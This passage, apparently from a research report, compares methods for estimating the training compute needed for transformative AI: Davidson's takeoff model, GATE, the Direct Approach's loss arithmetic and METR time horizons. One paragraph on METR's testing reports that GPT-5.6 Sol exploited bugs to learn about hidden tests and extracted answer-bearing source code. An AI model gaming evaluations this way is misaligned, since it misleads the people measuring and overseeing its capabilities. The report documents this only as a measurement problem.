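This fits with AI being much better suited to some tasks than to others. It does well when there is plenty of data, when mistakes do little harm, and when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Davidson compares this with automation since 1700, when most people worked on farms. Machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of that time, without coming close to doing all of them. AI might similarly take over 20% of today's tasks long before it could do the rest.

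The gap between the compute needed for 20% of tasks and for all tasks also depends on the total needed for all tasks. Davidson thought in 2023 that a training run of 10^27 effective FLOP would not be enough for 20% of tasks. The gap can then be at most nine orders of magnitude if all tasks take 10^36 FLOP, and at most two if they take 10^29. Drawing the gap and the total independently will therefore produce impossible combinations. When Davidson excluded these from his simulations, the median gap fell from 4 to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a median of about 3 to 4.

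*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed review of Davidson's report, questions the relevance of some of this evidence. The gap is between the easiest useful tasks and the hardest ones, so it is unclear why the compute separating a poor performance from a good one at the same task should matter. Computers went from beginner to champion at Go while remaining useless at many other things. The compute needed to cross the human range in Go can overstate the gap, because only the very best players earn a living from playing, or understate it, because the hardest task in the economy may be far harder for AI than Go.

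The reviewer also objects to how Davidson combines the evidence. The spread across benchmarks shows that the gap is at least about four orders of magnitude, since the economy contains a wider range of tasks than the benchmarks do. The estimate from IQ is another lower bound, and possibly a very loose one. A forecaster with one lower bound of two orders of magnitude and another of four should conclude that the gap is at least four, instead of averaging them to three. Some gaps may also add up. Training by reinforcement learning can take more than 10,000 times as much compute as training a language model of similar size. If the hardest tasks need reinforcement learning and also vary as much as the language benchmarks do, the gap could exceed eight orders of magnitude.

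This criticism is mostly right, so a gap of one or two orders of magnitude is hard to defend from brain size alone. The comparison with chimpanzees assumes that a system good enough for the hardest task is good enough for all the others, and AI's abilities have been much more uneven than that. But the benchmark evidence gives a firm lower bound only if developers train on the easy and hard tasks in the same way and the extrapolated scores are accurate. Partly automating jobs is also difficult, which raises the compute needed for the first 20% and still gives some reason to expect a smaller gap.

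### Estimating the shares in between

Davidson's model also needs the compute for every other share of tasks, which its code calculates from two numbers, the requirement for all tasks and the gap. With his best guesses, 50% of tasks take about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, 10% take 1.4 × 10^31 and 5% take 3.7 × 10^30. The code interpolates linearly between these points on a logarithmic scale.

Strangely, this means that raising the estimate for the hardest tasks can lower the estimate for the easiest ones, even when the forecaster has learned nothing new about easy tasks. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks are harder than Davidson thought and raises the requirement for all tasks to 10^39 FLOP, but still thinks that 20% of tasks take 10^32. The gap between the two estimates grows from four orders of magnitude to seven. The code stretches the spacing between the easy tasks in the same proportion,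 so the requirement for 5% of tasks falls to 3.2 × 10^29 FLOP, about a twelfth of what it was.

The effect on the forecast is large because Davidson assumes that investors start spending much more on AI once it could automate 6% of tasks. In the simulation, AI reaches this threshold about two and a half years earlier when the hardest tasks are made harder.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by setting the compute requirements for less than 20% of tasks as fixed fractions of the requirement for 20%. For instance, 10% of tasks could always take about a seventh as much compute as 20% do. However, evidence that the harder tasks are close together in difficulty might reasonably suggest that the easier ones are too, and fixed fractions would not reflect this.

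If the total stays at 10^36 FLOP, a larger gap makes AI that can do everything arrive sooner, because the easiest 20% of tasks then take less compute and AI starts to speed up research earlier. The reviewer found this counterintuitive and asked Davidson to point it out wherever it came up.

The reasoning is correct if the other inputs stay fixed, but usually at least one of them would change too. A forecaster might choose a larger gap because they expect companies to struggle to use AI for their harder tasks. The same difficulties would probably make AI less helpful in research, which could delay full automation. The model treats the gap and AI's usefulness in research as separate inputs, so the forecaster has to remember to change both.

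### GATE's version

*GATE* uses a simpler rule. Once training compute C passes a starting point C_0, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, until it reaches 100% at T:

share = s + (1 − s) × log(C / C_0) / log(T / C_0)

Here s is the share that computers can already do, which *GATE* sets at 10%. *GATE* uses a default T of 10^36.5 FLOP (about 3 × 10^36), a rough central value from Cotra's distribution, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41.

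C_0 depends on the distance between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025, which used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude. In the table of default values, the gap between C_0 and T covers 55% of it, or about 5.9 orders of magnitude, which puts C_0 at about 3.6 × 10^30 FLOP. (The text below the table gives 52%, which would double C_0.) The 55% figure is based on the assumption that AI will start to automate many more tasks after another decade of growth in compute.

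| Share of tasks | Davidson, training FLOP | *GATE*, training FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | up to 3.6 × 10^30 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 1.7 × 10^31 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 | 1.6 × 10^33 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 3 × 10^36 |

The two agree to within an order of magnitude, but they are far from independent. Both take their total from Cotra's distribution, so if its central estimate is off by a factor of a million, both totals are too. *GATE* also takes the idea of a gap from Davidson.

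If transformative AI means automating 50% of tasks rather than all of them, it requires about 200 times less compute in Davidson's model and about 2,000 times less in *GATE*. This choice of definition makes a large difference, though a much smaller one than the choice between Cotra's short and long horizons.

The shares also mean different things in the two models. Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because the AI market was worth at most about $100 billion a year. *GATE*'s starting share of 10% includes work that ordinary computers and other machines have taken over. One of its sources is a study that found a net change of about 10% in the tasks workers did between 1987 and 2017.

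Both models rank all tasks by the compute they need and assume that the largest training run covers every task below its level without further training, so the most compute-intensive task effectively determines what AI can do. This is reasonable for a general AI model that learns most tasks from the same pretraining. It makes the requirement too low if thousands of tasks each need their own data and training, as the vision tasks studied by Svanberg and colleagues did.

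Developers also need enough compute to run the model. In *GATE*, replacing one worker takes at least 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. *GATE* estimates that about 10^28 FLOP a year was available for running AI at the start of 2025. Even if a suitable model had already been trained, using all of that compute on the hardest tasks would replace only about 10,000 workers.

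Running compute can also replace some of the training compute. By default, *GATE* allows at most a 100,000-fold increase in running compute, which makes up for about 300 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^34 FLOP could therefore do every task in principle, but the hardest tasks would take far too much running compute for it to replace many people.

### Whether the list of tasks has an end

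A formula that reaches 100% at a known amount of compute assumes that there is a hardest task. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens without that assumption. It describes the economy as a distribution of tasks by the computation they require. As technology improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks.

If task complexity has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and full automation arrives in finite time. Otherwise, some tasks always remain, although their share may become very small. Korinek and Suh justify the limit by noting that the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. This is a good reason to think that finite running compute is enough for any task people can do. It is weaker evidence about training compute, because evolution may have needed vastly more computation to produce a brain than the brain needs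 to operate.

The length of the tail also affects the date of full automation. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), full automation takes 20 years in the baseline scenario and 5 years in a scenario with a shorter tail. The authors chose these distributions to match the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. The scenarios therefore show what would follow from each date and are not new evidence about which is right.

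The tail matters much less if the definition of transformative AI doesn't require every task. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and that every tenfold increase in compute halves the share still left to people. AI would reach 50% of tasks at about 5 × 10^32 FLOP and 95% at 10^36, but it would never reach 100%, so a definition that required every task would give no finite estimate. If the definition required only half of all tasks, the tail could be ignored.

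Even a few tasks left to people can hold back growth, though. Davidson's lower figure for the increase in output is 20-fold when people still do 5% of tasks, whereas labour sets no fixed limit once AI can do everything. A forecaster can stop well short of full automation when estimating a single large rise in output, but has to know more about the last few tasks to forecast sustained growth at many times the usual rate.

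The set of tasks in the economy may also change as AI automates them. *GATE* acknowledges that its tasks are fixed and differ only in complexity, so it does not distinguish manual from cognitive work or allow for new tasks. After farming was mechanised, people moved into jobs that hardly anyone had done before. If that happens again, AI that can do every cognitive task of 2020 might still leave a large part of the economy to people.

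A forecaster could include future tasks in the requirement, but would have to guess what they will be. The requirement would also depend on the date, because a slower transition leaves more time for new tasks to appear. A model that could learn unfamiliar jobs as quickly as a person would largely avoid this problem, since it could learn new tasks as they arose. That is a reason to prefer Cotra's definition, even though such learning may need a long horizon.

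## Estimating the requirement from training loss

Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach uses a single threshold instead of separate estimates for each task. The threshold is the amount of a model's writing that an expert would have to read to distinguish it from a human's. The forecaster converts that amount into a training loss, and the loss into the training compute needed to reach it.

### How loss measures whether text looks human

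The scaling law is the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues take the floor, E, to be the entropy of natural text. This is the loss of a perfect predictor, which assigns each possible next word a probability equal to how often people continue the passage with that word. A real model's loss exceeds E by the sum of the penalties for limited parameters (N) and limited training tokens (D).

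This shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model's predictions. It also measures how much evidence each token gives about who wrote a text. If people follow a certain phrase with "however" 20% of the time and the model does so 10% of the time, a judge who knows both figures and sees "however" should double the odds that a person wrote the text. The judge has gained ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of evidence. A nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms, and the losses here are in nats per token. Other words are evidence that the model wrote the text, but averaged over text that people wrote, the evidence for a human author is L − E nats per token.

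The judge starts at even odds and keeps reading until reaching a chosen level of confidence, which is a sequential probability ratio test. The average number of tokens needed is inversely proportional to L − E, so halving that gap doubles the number of tokens.

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of samples the judge needs. In their example, a chess program has a k-performance of 250 if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell it from another grandmaster. Most games end sooner than that, so the program is probably about as good as a grandmaster.

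Real experts are much worse than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the weight of each piece of evidence by a slowdown factor. An expert with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as many tokens as the ideal judge. On average, such an expert is equivalent to one who notices one piece of evidence in 50 and interprets it perfectly.

The calculation also treats language as a stationary ergodic process, which roughly means that any long enough text gives the same average evidence per token. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language isn't like this, since a word can depend on something written arbitrarily far back.

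### A worked example

Barnett and Besiroglu's input ranges, based on estimates by Epoch AI's staff, imply a median k-performance of about 21,000 tokens and a median slowdown of about 53.4. The k-performance length is meant to represent scientific writing. Its median is nearly four times the length of the average scientific paper, which Epoch AI puts at 5,600 tokens.

The following arithmetic does not appear in their paper, but it uses these medians and a confidence of 90%:

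1. At 90% confidence the odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. The judge is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, so the average evidence on stopping is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats.
2. An expert with a slowdown of 53.4 needs text containing 53.4 × 1.76, or about 94 nats.
3. Spread over 21,000 tokens, that is about 0.0045 nats per token.

The model's loss must therefore be within 0.0045 of E. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above E, so an expert would identify its writing after about 380 tokens, or fewer than 300 words.

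Reaching the target takes the least compute when α times the parameter penalty equals β times the data penalty. With A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the parameter penalty is 0.00203 and the data penalty is 0.00247. Solving 406.4 / N^0.34 = 0.00203 gives about 3.9 × 10^15 parameters, and solving 410.7 / D^0.28 = 0.00247 gives about 4.4 × 10^18 tokens. The training requirement is six times the product of these two numbers, or about 10^35 FLOP.

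The table repeats the calculation with other published constants for the same formula.

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 3.9 × 10^15 | 4.4 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^35 |
| The same, before rounding | 4.1 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 5.4 × 10^34 |
| Re-estimated in 2024 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 2.6 × 10^32 |
| Fitted to C4, a set of web pages | 1.6 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^16 | 3.1 × 10^32 |

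In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the constants. They reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from the colours and positions of points in a published chart, and found that the published formula fitted them badly, partly because β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of that team's lead authors later confirmed. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

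The correction lowers the requirement by a factor of about 400, mostly because the model needs far less data. With the larger β, extra text reduces the loss faster. The new constants are also more believable because they match the 20 tokens per parameter that the original team found by other methods. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla and more than 1,000 for the model in the first row.

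The last row uses constants from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and comes close to the re-estimate. This check is useful but not fully independent, since that fit also uses data from Hoffmann and colleagues and assumes that α and β are equal. A forecaster using the Direct Approach today should start from about 3 × 10^32 FLOP rather than 10^35.

### How much depends on the judge

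Small changes in the target loss have very large effects on compute. Doubling the required k-performance multiplies the compute requirement by about 50 with the re-estimated constants and by about 90 with the published ones. The relationship between compute and k-performance is linear, as Barnett and Besiroglu describe it, only on their chart's logarithmic axes. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

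| Standard | Allowed gap | FLOP, published constants | FLOP, re-estimated constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median inputs | 0.0045 | 10^35 | 3 × 10^32 |
| One average paper (5,600 tokens) | 0.017 | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Slowdown of 10 | 0.0008 | 6 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^36 |
| Slowdown of 290 | 0.024 | 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Ideal judge (no slowdown) | 0.00008 | 2 × 10^46 | 10^42 |

The slowdown factor lowers the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude compared with an ideal judge, but its value comes from an internal poll. Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective input. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring it with an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers would reward volunteers for speed and accurate confidence, and compare their performance with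 an ideal judge's. The same experiment could test whether the slowdown is constant across different kinds of text.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, doubts that a constant factor describes human judgement, because people who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it and reach a conclusion sooner. He suggests that judges also have an error rate, meaning that they sometimes mistake evidence for one side for evidence for the other. The objection is weaker if the expert is missing most of the evidence, because nobody can correct for clues they haven't noticed. But experts can learn which clues to look for. If this reduced their slowdown from 53 to 10, the requirement in the table would rise by four orders of magnitude or more.

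### From an upper bound to a distribution of dates

Barnett and Besiroglu call the result a soft upper bound. They argue that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert, since any serious failing would reveal the difference. But a model doesn't have to be indistinguishable from an expert to be as competent. A program can play Go extremely well without playing like a person, and a developer might find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than copying human writing so closely. The bound is soft because the scaling law or the chosen inputs could be wrong.

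Epoch AI's interactive model replaces the single inputs with probability distributions. Required k-performance has an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and α and β each have a standard deviation of 0.05. With the published constants and the median target, raising β alone by one standard deviation lowers the requirement to about 10^32 FLOP, while lowering β by the same amount raises it to about 10^39 FLOP. Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated a standard error of 0.02 for each exponent. The page describing the model also gives A as 306, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues give 406.4. If the calculation used 306, the requirement would be a little under half as large.

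Epoch AI then makes two adjustments. Some of the distribution lies below 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, which had not produced transformative AI. The model therefore treats past training runs as a series of chances for transformative AI to appear, which lowers the probability of requirements just above 10^25 FLOP as well as those below it. Simply cutting off the distribution at 10^25 FLOP would leave slightly larger requirements as likely as before.

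The other adjustment turns an upper bound into something closer to a central estimate. It moves every requirement closer to 10^25, multiplying the distance in orders of magnitude by five sevenths. A requirement of 10^35 becomes about 10^32, and the re-estimated 2.6 × 10^32 would become about 2 × 10^30. An adjustment of this size is consistent with Epoch AI's view that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models of this general kind remained dominant. But the adjustment is a judgement about how much less compute other methods might need, and the loss formula provides no evidence for it.

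When projections of spending, hardware and algorithms were added, the model's default settings gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI warned readers not to take these figures as its authors' overall view, since the model mainly extends existing trends. The model also treats the requirement as applying to 2023 algorithms, although Hoffmann and colleagues published their formula in 2022. At the model's baseline rate of algorithmic progress, a one-year difference changes the requirement by a factor of 2.5.

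### Extending the formula far beyond its data

Hoffmann and colleagues' runs at fixed compute budgets used at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Even the re-estimated requirement is 11 orders of magnitude larger than that, and nearly nine orders of magnitude larger than Chinchilla's training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curve in their results, which made projections from their smallest models differ from those based on larger ones, but they did not include it in their formula.

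In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show how quickly such extrapolations become unreliable. They fitted the same five-constant formula to four published sets of training runs, including the data reconstructed by Besiroglu and colleagues, and then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest training compute, the resulting estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arose because the standard fitting method often missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, estimates from two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of about 75. A factor of 300 is two and a half orders of magnitude, a small fraction of the range over which the Direct Approach has to extrapolate.

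We also can't yet say what loss the target corresponds to. Besiroglu and colleagues' standard error for E is 0.03, nearly seven times the 0.0045 gap between the target loss and E. With their constants, a model meets the target at a loss of about 1.822, and an expert would need about 21,000 tokens to identify it. If Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded value for E is used instead, the same loss is 0.128 above the floor, and an expert would identify the model after about 730 tokens. A developer who measured a loss of 1.822 couldn't tell from it which of these was true.

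E might not be the entropy of human text. One reader of Barnett's work objected that E is only the lowest loss that a particular kind of model can reach on particular data. Barnett replied that E should equal the entropy for a sufficiently flexible model, but admitted that real models might never reach the entropy, for instance because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. If the true entropy were 0.1 nats below E, even a model trained with unlimited compute would be identifiable after about 940 tokens. In that case, the method would give no finite upper bound.

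*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice about dividing compute between parameters and data holds up well. This is reassuring for someone planning a training run, but the right ratio doesn't determine the floor on loss.

The formula also assumes that the model sees new text throughout training. The proportions that Hoffmann and colleagues list imply that their whole dataset held roughly 2.4 trillion tokens. Training at the re-estimated requirement would take about 9,000 times as many. A developer who ran out of text would have to repeat it, generate more or train in some other way, and the formula doesn't cover any of these cases.

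Most of that text would also come from the internet, whereas the target is scientific writing. Barnett agreed that this was a weakness and said he would have used a scaling law for scientific tasks if he had one. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) translates scaling laws from one dataset to another, with as few as eight models trained on the new data. A forecaster could use this method to predict the loss on scientific papers, but would still need to know the entropy of those papers to within a few thousandths of a nat.

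### What average loss can miss

Sempere questions whether a judge's confidence would rise gradually enough for the calculation to work. A model's output might usually be almost indistinguishable from human work but occasionally include something that gives it away, like a badly drawn hand in a picture. He expects this to cause little error, but it could cause a lot.

Suppose a model is perfect except that about one token in 220 is something no person would write. Its loss is only 0.0045 above E, which is the target in the worked example, but an expert who recognises such mistakes would identify the model after about 220 tokens. The calculation fails here because loss is measured on text that people wrote, so it barely changes when the model gives a little probability to nonsense. The judge reads the model's own text, which contains the nonsense. The two kinds of text provide nearly equal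 evidence per token when the model's probabilities are all close to the human ones, but scaling laws for average loss don't guarantee that they are.

Small improvements in loss can still matter a lot over long tasks because errors compound. In the 1,000-step process described in Interconnects' *Metaphors for what scaling may solve*, raising reliability per step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the overall success rate from 37% to about 90%. This supports Barnett and Besiroglu's view that the last small part of the gap is worth closing, but a forecaster would need to know which errors remain to predict how useful the model will be.

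The argument that indistinguishable work must be competent is strongest when the judge is very good, and Barnett and Besiroglu's definition allows the judge unlimited time and tools. But a slowdown of 53 means a human expert misses about 98% of the evidence. Some of what the expert misses will be harmless, such as a slight preference for certain words, but some might be a subtle mistake in a proof or an experiment that could never have worked. A forecaster who wants a reliable upper bound on the compute for scientific competence should therefore use a smaller slowdown, which makes the requirement much higher.

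Scientific papers also usually leave out most of the research, including failed experiments, discarded ideas and months spent repairing equipment. A model trained on finished papers could learn to write a convincing one without learning how to decide what to try next. Barnett replied that producing really good, non-fraudulent papers would require the model to carry out the essential steps of research in some form. That may be true if the judge can check the results, but a judge who sees only the text can't tell whether anyone did the experiment.

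Barnett accepted most of this criticism. He said he was trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long passages, and that turning this ability into scientific progress would require more than thinking well. He answered the objection that important papers go beyond everything written before by pointing out that models such as GPT-3.5 could already write new poems. New poems show that a model can do more than repeat its training data, but they are weak evidence that it could make a scientific discovery.

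Barnett and Besiroglu suggested testing the whole method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, by comparing its predictions with the compute that programs needed to master them. These games would be a fair test of whether the method gives an upper bound. They would be less helpful for choosing a k-performance for research, because the record of a game contains every move, while a scientific paper gives only the outcome for much of the work.

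A forecaster can also leave loss out of the calculation. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law relates training compute to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. With this method the forecaster doesn't have to interpret the loss, but still has to choose a test score as the threshold.

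### Reinforcement learning and longer running

Reinforcement learning after pretraining and using more compute to run the model can both make it more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. In programming, reinforcement learning rewards code that works, whether or not a person would have written it that way. A model may therefore become a better programmer while its output becomes easier to distinguish from a person's, which would lower its k-performance.

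This makes pretraining loss a poor indicator of how close AI is to being transformative. It is less of a problem for the upper bound. If training on text alone would be enough at 3 × 10^32 FLOP, a method that needs less compute can't raise the minimum. A forecaster should expect the true requirement to be lower than the bound, but has to include the compute for reinforcement learning, which the formula for C leaves out.

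Reinforcement learning may also supply information that finished text lacks, because a model that attempts a task gets feedback on which of its plans fail. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett and his former colleague Ege Erdil discussed the supply of data for agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions by itself. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett thought that large-scale reinforcement learning or records of people carrying out plans could enable models to do such tasks. Erdil answered that earlier breakthroughs had depended on compute growing by nine orders of magnitude in a decade, which may be impossible to repeat. Models could become transformative well before their pretraining loss reaches the target if Barnett is right, but if the right data remain scarce, they might reach the target and still be unable to run a research project.

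Extra running compute helps in a different way, by letting a model draft a paper, look for mistakes and rewrite it before the judge sees it. The final version may be much harder to identify as machine-written than the first draft, so a model with a higher pretraining loss could do the task. At *GATE*'s default limit, 100,000 times more running compute replaces about 300 times as much training compute, which would lower the re-estimated requirement from 2.6 × 10^32 to about 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

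Saving training compute this way greatly increases the compute needed for each piece of work. With the re-estimated constants, the smaller model would have about 10^14 parameters. Writing a 21,000-token document with 100,000 times the usual running compute would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, not far below the compute used to train Chinchilla. A single H100 running at full speed would need about 14 years to produce it. That might be worthwhile for an important discovery, but a developer who wanted to automate a large share of research would probably use more training compute instead.

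## Extrapolating measured capabilities against compute

A forecaster can also fit a curve to measured capabilities instead of training loss. The best-known such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. METR plots time horizon against release date, so a forecaster who wants to estimate the training compute required also has to work out how time horizon depends on compute.

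### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, ranging from picking out a shell script from four file names, which takes about three seconds, to software projects that take up to 30 hours. They timed more than 800 attempts by experienced professionals who knew the field but not the particular project. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

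Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, and s describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

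OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon was a fifth of that, s is about 0.86 and the curve gives:

| Task length | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 32 seconds | 99% |
| 3.6 minutes | 95% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |

The top two rows are only extrapolations, because Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure horizons at 95% with confidence.

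Finally, they plotted the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons had risen from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. At that rate, reaching a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) would take 6.5 more doublings after o3, or 3.7 years. Their own forecast for a one-month horizon runs from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

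Once each model has a single horizon, a task's length is the only property of the task that affects the forecast. Two eight-hour tasks count as equally hard, even though one may be much harder for models than the other.

### How far to trust the figures

Many errors in the task times change the horizons without changing the trend. If METR overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

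An error that grows with task length would change the measured trend. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, for instance, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

The choice of starting date matters more. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a set of 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long, up from 14 in the old set. It estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, attributes the faster pace to growth in reinforcement learning and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

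Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4). For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. A model that completes nearly every task provides few failures from which to estimate its limit.

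Cheating also makes capabilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests and extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts.

METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. They graded philosophical arguments less well than people did and did poorly when asked to design new tests for AI.

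### Time horizon and effective horizon length

METR's time horizon is easy to confuse with the effective horizon length in Cotra's formula. The time horizon describes the work a finished model can do, while effective horizon length is the amount of experience needed during training to tell whether a small change to the model helped. A model trained almost entirely to predict the next token has an effective horizon close to one token, but it could have a time horizon of several hours.

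The AI Futures Project uses Cotra's idea to explain why models have time horizons. People don't seem to have them in the same way, since a good programmer can write both short and long programs. The AI Futures Project guesses that AI training might be 90% next-token prediction and 9% simple programming problems and short essays, because these are quick and easy to grade. Models therefore get little practice at work with slow feedback, and fail at it. People don't practise long projects billions of times either, but the AI Futures Project argues that they learn from fewer examples and benefit from hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

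This explanation is plausible, but effective horizon length and time horizon still aren't interchangeable. If developers find a faster way to give feedback on a long task, its effective horizon length falls, while the model's time horizon may rise. Using a one-month time horizon as H in Cotra's formula would give about 4 × 10^36 FLOP for her central model, which would be right only if the average data point in training lasted a month.

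### Separating compute from everything else

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, an informal analysis, combined METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to tasks about five times as long. For the four GPT models alone, the factor was 3.2.

This correlation can't show how much of the improvement came from compute. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic axes, so the world's solar power capacity would also give a fairly neat line against time horizon. The slope is the ratio of the growth rates, so if compute grows fourfold a year and horizons 3.3-fold, the exponent is about 0.86, whatever the cause. Time horizon correlated better with release date than with compute, and by its own account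 the analysis can't separate compute from better algorithms. Qwen2 72B, for example, used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon.

A better test compares models that share the same algorithms but differ in compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each include several sizes trained in much the same way. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. Horizon scaled with compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute gave a horizon 2.8 times as long.

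The table shows what each estimate implies for going from a two-hour horizon to one month of work.

| Evidence | Gain from ten times the compute | Compute needed for one month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models in the informal analysis | 4.9 times | 590 times |
| GPT models only | 3.2 times | 6,000 times |
| Llama and Qwen, same algorithms | 2.8 times | 17,000 times |

The first two rows assume that algorithms keep improving alongside compute, as they did in the past. The last row assumes that algorithms stay the same, so it gives the increase in effective compute. That row is the best starting point for estimating a training requirement, but it comes from only two model families, whose results flattened slightly for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this may be because the Llama models all trained on the same text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. Correcting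 for this with Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula improved the fit.

The two families also show why the length of the tasks a model can do differs from its effective horizon length. The larger models could do longer tasks than the smaller ones, even though their developers had trained both in the same way, presumably with about the same effective horizon length.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly

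Whitfill and colleagues built a model to forecast how a slowdown in compute would affect time horizons. It starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute used for experiments. The second equation gives the rate at which algorithms improve. A positive β means improvements become harder to find, and λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments.

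Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so algorithms end up growing at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute, both grow at the same rate g, and:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

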